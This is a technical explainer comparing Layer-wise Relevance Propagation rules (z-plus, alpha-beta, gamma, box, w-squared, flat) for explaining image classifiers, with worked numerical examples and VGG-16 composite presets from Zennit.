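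In 2016, Zhang and colleagues published Excitation Backprop, a method that uses the same formula as z-plus. Anders and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic winner-take-all process that passes an output neuron's signal down to lower layers. The z-plus fractions work as probabilities because none is negative and they add up to 1. A random walk can therefore start at the output neuron and repeatedly move to one of the current neuron's inputs, chosen with these probabilities. From the example neuron, the walk moves to the first or second input with probability 1/2 each, and never to the third. If biases are left out, a pixel's relevance under z-plus is the logit times the probability that the walk ends at that pixel. Samek and colleagues point out that the two methods match because Zhang and colleagues assume that neurons' responses are never negative.

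### Evidence that z-plus removes

If the logit is positive, the z-plus rule can't produce negative relevance anywhere in the network. A pixel that lowered the score gets zero relevance if it made no positive contribution to any neuron that received relevance, which makes it indistinguishable from a pixel that had no effect. A pixel that mostly lowered the score can still get positive relevance, because it only needs to contribute positively to one such neuron.

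The rule also removes some evidence in favour of the class. When the example neuron's third input was itself a neuron, with contributions 6, 6 and −9, LRP-0 gave the input contributing −9 a relevance of 9 for reducing the activation of a neuron that counted against the class. Alpha 2, beta 1 gives that input 1, and gamma at 0.25 gives it 2.25. Under z-plus, the neuron has no relevance to pass on, so the input gets none from it.

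Applying such rules in every layer has a further cost, which is that heatmaps for different classes start to look alike.

### Neurons whose contributions all have the same sign

The alpha-beta formula assumes that a neuron has contributions of both signs. If the example neuron's third input is zero, the contributions are 2, 2 and 0, and N_j is zero. With α = 2 and β = 1, the supporting inputs still receive twice the neuron's relevance, but no opposing input receives the negative share that would cancel the excess. The total relevance therefore doubles at each layer of such neurons, and five layers would multiply it by 32.

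The second fraction in the formula is then 0/0. Zennit adds a stabilizer, one millionth by default, to its denominators. This makes the fraction zero and prevents an error, but the shares still sum to 2. Zennit's documentation describes no further correction. Software could fix this by using α = 1 and β = 0 for any neuron that has no negative contributions. An average-pooling layer, which replaces each patch of activations by its mean, consists entirely of such neurons because all its weights are positive.

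This fix would miss the case where the neuron also has a bias of −0.01. The bias is then the only member of the negative group and receives a share of −1. Relevance is conserved if the bias's share is counted, but the inputs together still receive twice what the neuron had.

In the opposite case, all of a ReLU neuron's inputs contribute negatively, and the neuron is active only if a positive bias outweighs them. For example, if the contributions are −1 and −2 and the bias is 5, the total is 2. With a relevance of 1 to distribute, LRP-0 gives the inputs −0.5 and −1 and the bias 2.5. Alpha 2, beta 1 gives the inputs −0.33 and −0.67, and gamma at 0.25 gives them −0.31 and −0.62. Under z-plus, the bias receives all the relevance, so this neuron adds nothing to the heatmap.

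Leaving the bias out of the denominator, an option in Zennit, changes these results. For LRP-0 and gamma, the denominator becomes −3 and the shares become 0.33 and 0.67, so both inputs get credit for activating a neuron that they were suppressing. Alpha 2, beta 1 keeps the right signs, but its shares sum to −1 instead of 1.

### Negative inputs and the generalized gamma rule

The plain gamma rule enlarges positive weights to favour positive contributions, which works only when the inputs are not negative. Inputs that come from a ReLU meet this condition, but inputs can be negative if they are pixel values shifted to average zero, or if the network uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. A positive weight on a negative input makes a negative contribution, which the rule then enlarges.

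Consider a neuron with activations −2, 1 and −3 and weights −1, 2 and 1. Its contributions are 2, 2 and −3, the same as the example neuron's. But the positive weights now belong to the second and third inputs, so the plain gamma rule enlarges one supporting and one opposing contribution. The denominator is

2 + 2(1 + γ) − 3(1 + γ) = 1 − γ

At γ = 0.25, the shares are 2.67, 3.33 and −5, which are larger in magnitude than under LRP-0. At γ = 1, the denominator is zero. At γ = 2, the shares are −2, −6 and 9, all with the wrong sign.

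The z-plus rule has the same weakness when computed from positive weights, as a_i w_ij⁺, which is how Samek and colleagues write it for positive activations. For this neuron, it gives shares of 0, −2 and 3. Taking the positive part of the whole product a_i w_ij instead gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as before. According to Zennit, which uses this second version, the original z-plus rule considers only positive inputs.

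Andéol and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, repaired the gamma rule for an image network with leaky ReLUs. Their generalized gamma rule enlarges the contributions whose sign agrees with the neuron's total. For a neuron with a positive total, the share of input i is proportional to

a_i⁺ (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) + a_i⁻ (w_ij + γ w_ij⁻)

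Positive activations are paired with enlarged positive weights and negative activations with enlarged negative weights, and both pairs make positive contributions. The expression therefore simplifies to z_ij + γ z_ij⁺. For a neuron with a negative total, the pairing is reversed and the expression becomes z_ij + γ z_ij⁻. The full rule is

R_i←j = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ P_j) · R_j if z_j > 0

R_i←j = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁻) / (z_j + γ N_j) · R_j if z_j < 0

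The neuron with negative inputs now gets 1.25, 1.25 and −1.5 at γ = 0.25, the same values as the example neuron. The formula printed in the paper has the wrong indices on some of the weights.

In a network with only standard ReLUs, where all activations are positive or zero, the generalized rule reduces to the plain one. At γ = 0, the generalized rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input even with leaky ReLUs, because a leaky ReLU's output divided by its total input equals its slope, as with a standard ReLU.

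Zennit implements only the generalized version, under the name Gamma. RelevancePropagation.jl, an LRP package for Julia, lists the plain and generalized rules separately in its *API Reference*, so users have to pick the right one for their network.

### Negative logits

The output layer usually has no ReLU, so the logit of the class being explained can be negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that the alpha-beta rule assumes positive activations, and that a negative logit may reverse the sign of all the relevance passed back.

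Suppose the output neuron receives contributions of 2, 2 and −5 from its three inputs, so the logit and its relevance are both −1. The third input makes the score negative, so a sensible explanation should give it negative relevance and the other two positive relevance.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| Generalized gamma 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
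| Plain gamma 1 | −1.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| z-plus | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The last three rules assign relevance with the wrong signs. They rest on the assumption that the positive contributions produced the neuron's output, so they give those inputs a positive fraction of a negative relevance. Every row sums to −1, so checking conservation wouldn't reveal the error. At γ = 0.25, the plain gamma rule is undefined because enlarging the positive contributions from 4 to 5 makes the denominator zero.

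The reversal occurs only when the neuron's total is negative, so negative relevance alone does not cause it. If the original example neuron has a relevance of −1, the rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 gives its inputs −1, −1 and 1, which have the same signs as under LRP-0. Using LRP-0 or the epsilon rule for the output layer avoids the reversal.

By default, RelevancePropagation.jl starts the backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit. This only rescales the heatmap if the logit is positive, but flips every sign in the table if it is negative. Alpha 2, beta 1 then gives the correct 1, 1 and −1, while LRP-0 gives −2, −2 and 5. Anyone using LRP-0 in the output layer to handle negative logits would need to turn this default off.

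### How much negative evidence gamma and alpha-beta keep

Both the gamma rule and the alpha-beta rule with β above zero give negative relevance to opposing inputs, but only the gamma rule accounts for how strong the opposition was. The next table shows the share of relevance that the example neuron's third input receives as that input varies, with the neuron's relevance held at 1.

| Third input's contribution | LRP-0 | Gamma 0.25 | Gamma 1 | Alpha 2, beta 1 |
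|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −1 |
| −1 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −1 |
| −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1 |
| −3.9 | −39 | −3.5 | −0.95 | −1 |

Under gamma, stronger opposition gets a larger negative share, whereas under alpha 2, beta 1, the opposing inputs together get a share of −1 however strong they are, provided there are any. The alpha 2, beta 1 rule doesn't always favour positive contributions. When the opposition is less than half as strong as the support, it gives opposing inputs more negative relevance than LRP-0 does. For example, if the supporting contributions total 4 and the only opposing contribution is −0.1, that contribution gets 39 times its LRP-0 share.

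This is because alpha-beta fixes the totals for the two groups in advance, while gamma fixes only how much a unit of opposition counts relative to a unit of support. Gamma is equivalent to an alpha-beta rule whose β varies from neuron to neuron. For the original example neuron, gamma at 0.25 matches α = 2.5 and β = 1.5. For the version with a contribution of −0.1, it matches β = 0.02. Gamma also avoids the doubling problem, since its β goes to zero as the opposition does.

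Authors mostly give practical reasons for their choices. Samek and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1 in 2016 because it gave "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", worked for a wide range of networks and could show contradicting evidence. Anders and colleagues call gamma a further improvement. They say it makes explanations more stable and reduces the influence of negative relevance as γ increases. Andéol and colleagues say a γ above zero makes explanations more robust, which they consider especially necessary in the first layers. They used 0.25 in layers 1 to 17 of their network and zero in layers 18 to 35.

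None of these statements comes with a direct test of gamma against alpha-beta. Carbone and colleagues used both rules, with γ at 0.1 and α at 1, to measure how much heatmaps change when someone deliberately perturbs an image to mislead the network. But they were comparing ways of training networks, and their finding that Bayesian networks, which average over many sets of weights, gave more stable heatmaps than ordinary ones under each rule doesn't favour either rule.

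The arithmetic makes gamma the better choice for reading the negative parts of a heatmap. With alpha 2, beta 1, a strong blue (negative) region may come from neurons that received almost no negative contributions. With gamma, the blue is weaker than with LRP-0, but its strength still depends on how much the inputs lowered each neuron's total.

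## Rules for the input layer

In a ReLU network, every layer above the first receives activations, which are never negative and are zero when the neuron below detected nothing. The first layer receives pixels or measurements. These can be negative, many have a lowest and a highest possible value, and zero can be a value like any other. For example, a black pixel may have the value 0, but its darkness may make an animal look like a black cat.

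Under LRP-0 and the rules built on it, an input of zero gets no relevance, even though the network can rely on it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that an image network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, which was mostly plain blue in those images. If the padding had been zero in every colour channel, an LRP-0 heatmap would have left it blank.

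The meaning of a zero input also depends on how the pixels are encoded. If the example neuron's inputs are pixels with values 2, 1 and 3, subtracting 2 from every pixel makes them 0, −1 and 1. Adding 4 to the neuron's bias compensates exactly, so the network gives the same output for every photograph. But the LRP-0 shares change from 2, 2 and −3 to 0, −2 and −1, with the remaining 4 on the bias. The second pixel's share changes from positive to negative even though the photograph and the network's output stay the same.

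### Root points and the w-squared rule

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a way to choose the reference deliberately. Montavon and colleagues look for a root point, a reference input at which the neuron's output is zero. The neuron's whole output is then due to the differences between the actual input and the root point. Writing x_i for the actual value of input i and r_i for its value at the root point, an active ReLU neuron has

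z_j = Σ_i w_ij (x_i − r_i)

Each term of this sum, divided by z_j, is the fraction of the neuron's relevance that input i receives.

A neuron with several inputs has infinitely many root points. To pick one, Montavon and colleagues start at the actual input and move in a straight line until the neuron's total reaches zero. If v_i is the amount by which input i changes per step along that line, the length of the path cancels out and the shares are

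R_i←j = v_i w_ij / (Σ_k v_k w_kj) · R_j

Choosing a rule then means choosing a direction. Moving toward the all-zero input, with v_i = x_i, gives LRP-0, which is appropriate only if that input is a sensible endpoint.

If the inputs can take any real value, a natural choice is the nearest root point, which switches the neuron off with the smallest overall change. The shortest path runs along the weights themselves, so v_i = w_ij, and the result is the w-squared rule:

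R_i = Σ_j w_ij² / (Σ_k w_kj²) · R_j

The example neuron has weights 1, 2 and −1, whose squares add up to 6, so the inputs get 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 of its relevance. Its nearest root point is about (1.83, 0.67, 3.17). The third input gets positive relevance despite its negative weight because its actual value, 3, is lower than its value at the root point, and lowering an input with a negative weight raises the output.

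### The box rule

For pixels, the nearest root point may not be a possible image. For example, reaching it may require making a black pixel darker than black. Montavon and colleagues therefore derived a second rule for inputs with a lowest possible value l_i and a highest possible value h_i.

The search now heads for the image that would suppress the neuron most. Every pixel with a positive weight moves toward its lowest value, and every pixel with a negative weight moves toward its highest. Any point on the way is a possible image. This gives the box rule:

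R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / (Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻)) · R_j

As before, w_ij⁺ and w_ij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. For a positive weight, the numerator is the weight times the pixel's distance above its minimum. For a negative weight, it is the weight's absolute value times the pixel's distance below its maximum.

With bounds of 0 and 4, the example neuron gives

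| Pixel | Value | Weight | Distance that counts | Numerator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 above the minimum | 2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 above the minimum | 2 | 0.4 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 1 below the maximum | 1 | 0.2 |

The denominator, 5, is the difference between the neuron's actual total of 1 and the lowest total any image could give it, which is −4. The third pixel lowers the total by 3, so LRP-0 gives it −3. It could have lowered the total by 4, so the box rule gives it a numerator of 1, the difference between the two amounts.

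A positive share therefore means less under the box rule than under LRP-0. The third pixel's 0.2 means only that another value would have suppressed the neuron more, not that the pixel supported the neuron. The box rule can't show that a pixel opposed a first-layer neuron, because no numerator is negative as long as the pixels stay within their bounds. The w-squared rule can't show this either. Blue areas in a heatmap from either rule come from neurons whose relevance was already negative, and those neurons pass negative relevance to every pixel that gets a share.

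Montavon and colleagues compared the w-squared and box rules on a small network that detected a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The pixels ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and the network had one hidden layer of 400 neurons. Both rules conserved relevance and put most of it on the right digit. Both produced blurred heatmaps, but the box heatmaps aligned well with the strokes, while the w-squared heatmaps were not perfectly aligned. This difference was judged by eye, but it fits the formulas, since only the box rule uses the pixel values. The alpha-beta and epsilon rules gave sharper heatmaps on the same digits but at some settings put negative relevance on the black background. Background pixels could receive relevance under these rules because black was encoded as −0.5 rather than 0.

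The derivation assumes that the neuron's bias is zero or negative and that zero lies within the bounds, which together guarantee a root point on the path. Real networks also have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues add any positive bias to the denominator, so that the bias absorbs some relevance. The formula in Anders and colleagues has no bias term. In the shifted encoding from before, the pixels are 0, −1 and 1, the bounds are −2 and 2, and the bias is 4. Without a bias term, the pixels' shares are still 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With one, the denominator rises to 9, the shares become 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the result again depends on the encoding.

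### The flat rule

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. If neuron j has n_j inputs,

R_i = Σ_j (1 / n_j) · R_j

where the sum runs over the neurons that input i feeds. Each of the example neuron's pixels gets 1/3. The formula printed in Anders and colleagues divides by the number of neurons in the upper layer instead, which conserves relevance only if the two layers are the same size.

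Anders and colleagues point out that deep Taylor decomposition can't produce the flat rule, because the flat rule disregards both activations and weights. In the formula for the shares, every share has the input's weight as a factor, so an input with a weight of zero must get nothing, whatever the root point. The flat rule gives that input as much as any other. For a neuron without zero weights, one could work backward to a root point that yields equal shares, but this point is hard to defend as a reference because it would have to change the least influential pixels the most.

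### A black pixel under each rule

To see what the rules do with a value of zero, make the first and third pixels of the example neuron black and leave the second at 1. The neuron's total is then 2. With its relevance still at 1 and the bounds at 0 and 4, the shares are:

| Rule | First pixel (black, weight 1) | Second pixel (value 1, weight 2) | Third pixel (black, weight −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
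| LRP-0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Box | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| w-squared | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| Flat | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

LRP-0 gives neither black pixel any relevance, whereas the box rule gives a black pixel relevance only through negative weights, from neurons that would have responded less if the pixel had been brighter. The third pixel gets most of the relevance here because it is as far from its maximum as possible. This is the desired behaviour for a detector of dark spots surrounded by light, since the darkness in the middle is part of the evidence.

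The w-squared rule also assigns relevance to the first pixel. Its root point is (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the first pixel gets a sixth of the relevance for being brighter than −1/3, a value no pixel can have. The flat rule gives each of the two black pixels a third only because they lie in the neuron's patch.

### Bounds after pixel normalization

Image networks rarely receive raw pixel values. With the usual constants for networks trained on ImageNet, the software first scales each colour channel to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the channel's average (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divides by its standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). Black and white then have these values:

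| Channel | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Green | −2.04 | 2.43 |
| Blue | −1.80 | 2.64 |

The box rule's bounds have to be in the same units as the network's input, so they run from about −2.1 to 2.6 across the three channels. Bounds of 0 and 1, the limits of the original image, would put most pixels outside the box and produce negative numerators.

After the mean is subtracted from the input, zero represents the average colour rather than black. LRP-0 then gives no relevance to a pixel of average colour but can give a lot to a black one, the reverse of what it does with raw pixel values. The box rule treats black and white the same as it does with raw values, provided its bounds are set separately for each channel.

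Published settings differ. The example code in Anders and colleagues uses −3 and 3 as the lower and upper limits for VGG-16. That code runs on random numbers from a normal distribution, which has no true limits, so these values are only a reasonable range for the demonstration. They are too wide for photographs. A black pixel's red value is then 0.88 above the lower limit, so through a positive weight it gets about a sixth of the relevance a white pixel would get, instead of none.

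Another setting in use is −1.99 and 2.44, the averages of the three channels' limits. These bounds are slightly too narrow for some channels. A black pixel's red value lies 0.13 below the lower bound, so it gets a small negative share of relevance through positive weights. Giving each channel its own pair of bounds avoids both errors.

Bounds that are much too wide make the pixel values matter less. The original example neuron's shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with bounds of 0 and 4, but 0.29, 0.54 and 0.17 with bounds of −10 and 10. As the bounds widen further in both directions, the shares approach 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4, which are proportional to the absolute weights and don't depend on the pixel values. The rule then resembles older measures of input importance that Montavon and colleagues mention, which use absolute weights in much the same way.

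### What ignoring the input values means

The w-squared and flat rules ignore the input values, so each first-layer neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in the same proportions for every image. The heatmap still differs between images because the neurons' relevances depend on the image, but it shows only which patches mattered, not which pixels within them. In a convolutional layer with small filters, little detail is lost because each patch is only a few pixels wide.

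In exchange, the heatmap doesn't depend on which input value is encoded as zero. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give this invariance to translations in the input domain as an advantage of the flat rule. The next table compares the rules under two changes of encoding, with the weights and biases adjusted so that the network's outputs stay the same. It assumes that the box rule's bounds change with the data and that the rule's denominator has no bias term.

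| Rule | Same heatmap after adding a constant to the inputs? | Same heatmap after changing one input's unit? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No | Yes |
| Box | Yes | Yes |
| w-squared | Yes | No |
| Flat | Yes | Yes |

The weakness of the w-squared rule is that its results depend on the units of the inputs. If a network takes a person's height in metres with a weight of 2, the equivalent network for millimetres has a weight of 0.002. The squared weight falls by a factor of a million, so height receives almost no relevance. This hardly matters for photographs, because the three colour channels have nearly the same scale.

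The flat rule is useless in dense layers because it ignores both values and weights. Every input feeds every neuron, so every input gets the same total. If a dense layer has three inputs and two neurons with relevances of 3 and −1, each input gets 2/3. The heatmap for any image would therefore be a single colour. In the digit network, whose first layer was dense, each of the 1,568 pixels would have received 1/1,568 of the relevance. The flat rule works in convolutional layers only because each neuron takes input from a limited patch, so its position still gives some information about where the evidence is.

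### Coarser heatmaps on purpose

Applying the flat rule in a convolutional layer blurs the relevance map. The user can control the map's resolution by choosing how many successive layers use the rule, since each one blurs the map again.

In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) proposed this after comparing a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, a "bag of words" model. LRP could trace the Fisher vector classifier's score back to patches of the image but not to pixels, so earlier work had spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. The resulting heatmaps were coarser than the network's. The 2016 paper turned this workaround into an option where the user picks a cut-off layer, and from there down relevance follows only the layout of the connections.

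Suppose the cut-off lies above three convolutional layers, each with 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. A neuron at the top of this stack receives input from a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The flat rule gives more of the neuron's relevance to the middle of the patch than to the edges, because more paths lead to the middle. The central pixel gets 49/729 of the relevance, or 6.7%, and each corner pixel gets 1/729, or 0.14%. Each neuron therefore produces a blurred spot, and the heatmap is the sum of many such spots.

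Filters that move several pixels at a time leave a pattern in the heatmap. In CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so along each axis some pixels lie under two filter positions and others under three. Under the flat rule, uniform relevance would therefore turn into a faint grid. Montavon and colleagues could also see the first layer's step size when they enlarged a box-rule heatmap of a volcano.

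According to Bach and colleagues, fine maps show the local cues a classifier responds to, while coarse maps show which areas it responds to overall. In one of their examples, a photograph of a chair, the finer map made it clear that the Fisher vector classifier mostly used the chair's own structure, which was hard to see in the coarse map. They suggested that a medical expert might use a coarse map to find malignant tissue in a large image and a fine one to check the classifier's decision, but they didn't test this.

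Kohlbrenner and colleagues vary how many layers of VGG-16 use the flat rule, from none to all convolutional and pooling layers, and compare the heatmaps for one photograph of a cat and a dog. Without the flat rule, the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights the fur pattern. With the flat rule in all of these layers, it becomes a rough patch over the animal. They note that this result closely resembles Class Activation Mapping, which enlarges a map from the last convolutional layer to the size of the image. The LRP version can also carry negative relevance down to the pixels.

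A coarse map can also make networks easier to compare. In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) explained the predictions of four networks on photographs of faces. The networks' bottom-layer filters ranged from 2 to 11 pixels wide, so the heatmaps would have differed in grain even if the networks had relied on the same parts of the face. The researchers used the flat rule in some of the lower layers to make the grain more similar. However, this would also hide a real difference if, for example, one network used the edge of the eyelid and another used the iris.

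### Pixels, tabular features and EEG signals

The box rule is the best default for pixels. It uses both the pixel values and their allowed range, and with correct bounds it doesn't depend on the normalization. The flat rule is better for a coarser map, provided that the layer is convolutional. Showing which individual pixels lower a neuron's activation requires LRP-0 or the generalized gamma rule, and the result then depends on which pixel value is encoded as zero.

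Standardized tabular features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure expressed in standard deviations from the average, have no fixed limits. The derivation by Montavon and colleagues gives the w-squared rule for such inputs, and standardization removes the rule's problem with units. But the first layer of a tabular network is usually dense, so w-squared divides each neuron's relevance in the same way for a patient with average blood pressure and one with dangerously high blood pressure. This is a serious drawback when explaining one patient's prediction. Since zero represents the average patient, LRP-0 or the epsilon rule is often the better choice. Features with real limits, such as percentages or yes-or-no answers, suit the box rule, with separate bounds for each feature.

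An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp. The voltages swing above and below zero and have no natural limits. The box rule could use the recording equipment's limits, but these can be so wide that the signal would barely affect the rule's result. LRP-0 gives zero relevance wherever the voltage is zero, which happens twenty times a second in a 10-hertz wave, so the heatmap cuts a continuous piece of evidence into stripes. The w-squared rule avoids the stripes and works with unbounded inputs, so it is the most suitable of the three input-layer rules, although Montavon and colleagues tested it only on images. The flat rule would work for filters that slide along the time axis, but many EEG networks also have filters that span all the electrodes at once. In those filters, it would give every electrode the same relevance and erase any information about where on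 the scalp the signal came from.

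## Choosing a rule for each kind of layer

An input rule covers only one of VGG-16's sixteen layers, and a composite needs a rule for each of the other fifteen. The usual argument for how to choose them comes from a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and four co-authors. The overview divides a network into four zones, with LRP-0 at the top, the epsilon rule in the middle, the gamma rule below that and an input rule at the pixels. Montavon implements the scheme in his tutorial, and Anders and colleagues restate the reasons for it.

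Parts of the argument follow from the formulas, but others are claims about trained networks, which only measurements could confirm. The case for the gamma rule rests largely on how the heatmaps look.

### Upper layers and shared neurons

VGG-16 ends in two hidden dense layers of 4,096 neurons each and a dense output layer with one neuron for each of 1,000 classes. Each hidden layer has about four neurons per class, so classes probably have to share them. Anders and colleagues say that upper layers are likely to entangle concepts for this reason. In Montavon's example, a photograph of a castle, the three highest logits are 11.0 for "castle", 9.5 for "church" and 9.4 for "monastery". These classes presumably share neurons that respond to things like towers and stone walls.

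A rule for these layers has to preserve the differences in how classes use the neurons they share. Suppose the example neuron, whose inputs contribute 2, 2 and −3, is the output neuron for "cat". The output neuron for "dog" has the same inputs, but its weight for the third is zero, so its contributions are 2, 2 and 0. If each explanation starts with a relevance of 1, the shares are:

| Rule | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
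|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 2, −3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 1.25, 1.25, −1.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| z-plus | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The z-plus rule passes down the same relevances for both classes, so no choice of rules in the layers below can make the two explanations differ. LRP-0 passes down different relevances because the third input contributes negatively to the cat score and nothing to the dog score.

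Anders and colleagues describe LRP-0 as close to the function and therefore insensitive to entanglement. In a ReLU network, a neuron's relevance under LRP-0 is exactly its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation. Only two layers of ReLUs lie between the logit and the convolutional part of VGG-16, so the usual objection that gradients become noisy with depth applies less there. By the path-counting argument for untrained networks, two such layers reduce the correlation between the gradients for two inputs to 0.25, while all fifteen in the network would reduce it to about 0.00003.

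Counting neurons isn't enough to show that the upper layers are more entangled, which has to be tested empirically. The second convolutional layer has only 64 different detectors for all 1,000 classes, so by the same count it should be more entangled, yet the scheme uses gamma there. The order of the layers is a better reason to treat the upper layers differently. Classes first differ in the weights of their output neurons, and if a rule drops that difference at the top, the whole heatmap loses it. Lower layers receive relevances that already contain the difference.

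### Middle layers and faint responses

The argument for using the epsilon rule in the middle layers is that stacking many layers and sharing weights between positions can produce spurious attributions, which epsilon filters out. The problem with stacking is the noisy gradients mentioned earlier.

Weight sharing adds to the problem because one detector runs at many positions, 784 of them in the middle of VGG-16. Suppose a detector for tower windows has a total of 10 at a window and 0.1 at the other 783 positions, where it responds faintly to grass and sky, and that each neuron's relevance equals its total. Under LRP-0, the faint neurons together pass down a relevance of 78.3, nearly eight times as much as the neuron at the window. With epsilon at 0.25, the faint neurons pass down 22.4 and the neuron at the window passes down 9.8. With epsilon at 0.01, which Anders and colleagues give as an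 example of a common setting, the faint neurons still pass down 71.2.

A large enough epsilon can therefore suppress faint responses, though even at 0.25 they still outweigh the strong one here. The premise also holds only if the faint responses are spurious, which has to be tested on the particular network.

### Lower layers and whole features

Anders and colleagues justify gamma by saying that one usually can't attribute the abstract concepts formed in the lower layers to single pixels. They say gamma spreads relevance uniformly over the whole feature, which makes heatmaps easier to interpret.

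"Uniformly" is too strong. Gamma multiplies all of a neuron's positive contributions by the same factor, so two inputs that contribute 4 and 1 get shares in the ratio 4 : 1 at every gamma. Only the flat rule would make them equal. Gamma fills in features by another route, which is to reduce cancellation between shares from different neurons. Take an input that feeds two neurons, each with contributions of 2, 2 and −3 and a relevance of 1. The input supplies one of the 2s to the first neuron and the −3 to the second. Its relevance is the sum of its two shares:

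| Rule | Share from the first neuron | Share from the second neuron | Relevance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 1.25 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| Gamma 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| z-plus | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An input in the lower layers of VGG-16 can feed hundreds of neurons, increasing the activation of some and decreasing that of others. Its relevance is the sum of what it receives from these neurons, and under LRP-0 the sign of this sum can easily differ between neighbouring pixels. As gamma increases in LRP-gamma, more of these sums become positive, and the feature appears as a solid area instead of a mixture of red and blue dots.

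This follows from arithmetic, but the claim that the solid area is a better explanation rests on people finding such heatmaps easier to read. A drawback is that the input in the table, which opposed the two neurons on balance, ends up with positive relevance at gamma 1. The alpha-beta rule has a similar effect, and Anders and colleagues list it for lower convolutional layers, with alpha set to 1 or 2.

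The reason for the fourth zone is mathematical, since pixel values don't meet the assumptions behind the rules for ReLU activations.

### Ready-made composites

The Zennit documentation page *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes five presets that combine the epsilon rule with another rule for convolutional layers. The last row of the table shows Montavon's implementation of the four-zone scheme for VGG-16. "RMS" is the root mean square of a layer's totals.

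| Composite | First layer | Other convolutional layers | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | Same as other layers of its type | z-plus | Epsilon, one millionth |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | Flat | z-plus | Epsilon, one millionth |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | Same as other layers of its type | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Epsilon, one millionth |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | Flat | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Epsilon, one millionth |
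| EpsilonGammaBox | Box, with bounds from the user | Gamma 0.25 | Epsilon, one millionth |
| Montavon's four zones | Box | Lower six: gamma 0.25. Upper six: epsilon, 0.25 × RMS | LRP-0 |

With an epsilon of one millionth, LRP-epsilon is practically LRP-0, so the presets match Montavon's choice for the dense layers despite their names. But none of them has a zone where epsilon filters anything. Raising epsilon in a preset changes the rule only in the dense layers, where the four-zone argument supports LRP-0.

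The rule for the convolutional layers also determines which layers can produce the blue regions in a heatmap. With z-plus, a layer can pass on negative relevance but not create it, so under EpsilonPlus all the blue in a VGG-16 heatmap comes from contributions in the three dense layers that directly or indirectly opposed the class. Under EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 and EpsilonGammaBox, the convolutional layers can also create negative relevance.

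The two Flat presets apply the flat rule to the first layer even if that layer is dense. This makes them useless for networks that start with a dense layer, because the heatmap would be a single colour.

### VGG-16 under EpsilonGammaBox

The next table goes from the output down to the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. It counts only layers with weights.

| Layer | Type | Size | EpsilonGammaBox | Montavon's four zones |
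|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Dense | 1,000 neurons | Epsilon, one millionth | LRP-0 |
| 14–15 | Dense | 4,096 neurons each | Epsilon, one millionth | LRP-0 |
| 11–13 | Convolutional | 512 detectors at 14 × 14 positions | Gamma 0.25 | Epsilon, 0.25 × RMS |
| 8–10 | Convolutional | 512 detectors at 28 × 28 positions | Gamma 0.25 | Epsilon, 0.25 × RMS |
| 5–7 | Convolutional | 256 detectors at 56 × 56 positions | Gamma 0.25 | Gamma 0.25 |
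| 3–4 | Convolutional | 128 detectors at 112 × 112 positions | Gamma 0.25 | Gamma 0.25 |
| 2 | Convolutional | 64 detectors at 224 × 224 positions | Gamma 0.25 | Gamma 0.25 |
| 1 | Convolutional | 64 detectors at 224 × 224 positions | Box | Box |

In Montavon's castle example, the backward pass would start with a relevance of 11.0 at the output neuron for "castle". An epsilon of one millionth absorbs less than a ten-millionth of that relevance. Layer 16 divides the rest among its bias and the 4,096 neurons below it. After layers 15 and 14, the relevance is spread over 25,088 activations (512 detectors at 7 by 7 positions). Each activation's relevance is practically the activation times the derivative of the logit, so evidence against a castle has not been weakened.

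These 25,088 activations are the output of a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest activation in each 2-by-2 patch. VGG-16 has five such layers. Zennit passes all the relevance to the largest activation, while Montavon treats the layer as average pooling. Both pass relevance through the ReLUs unchanged.

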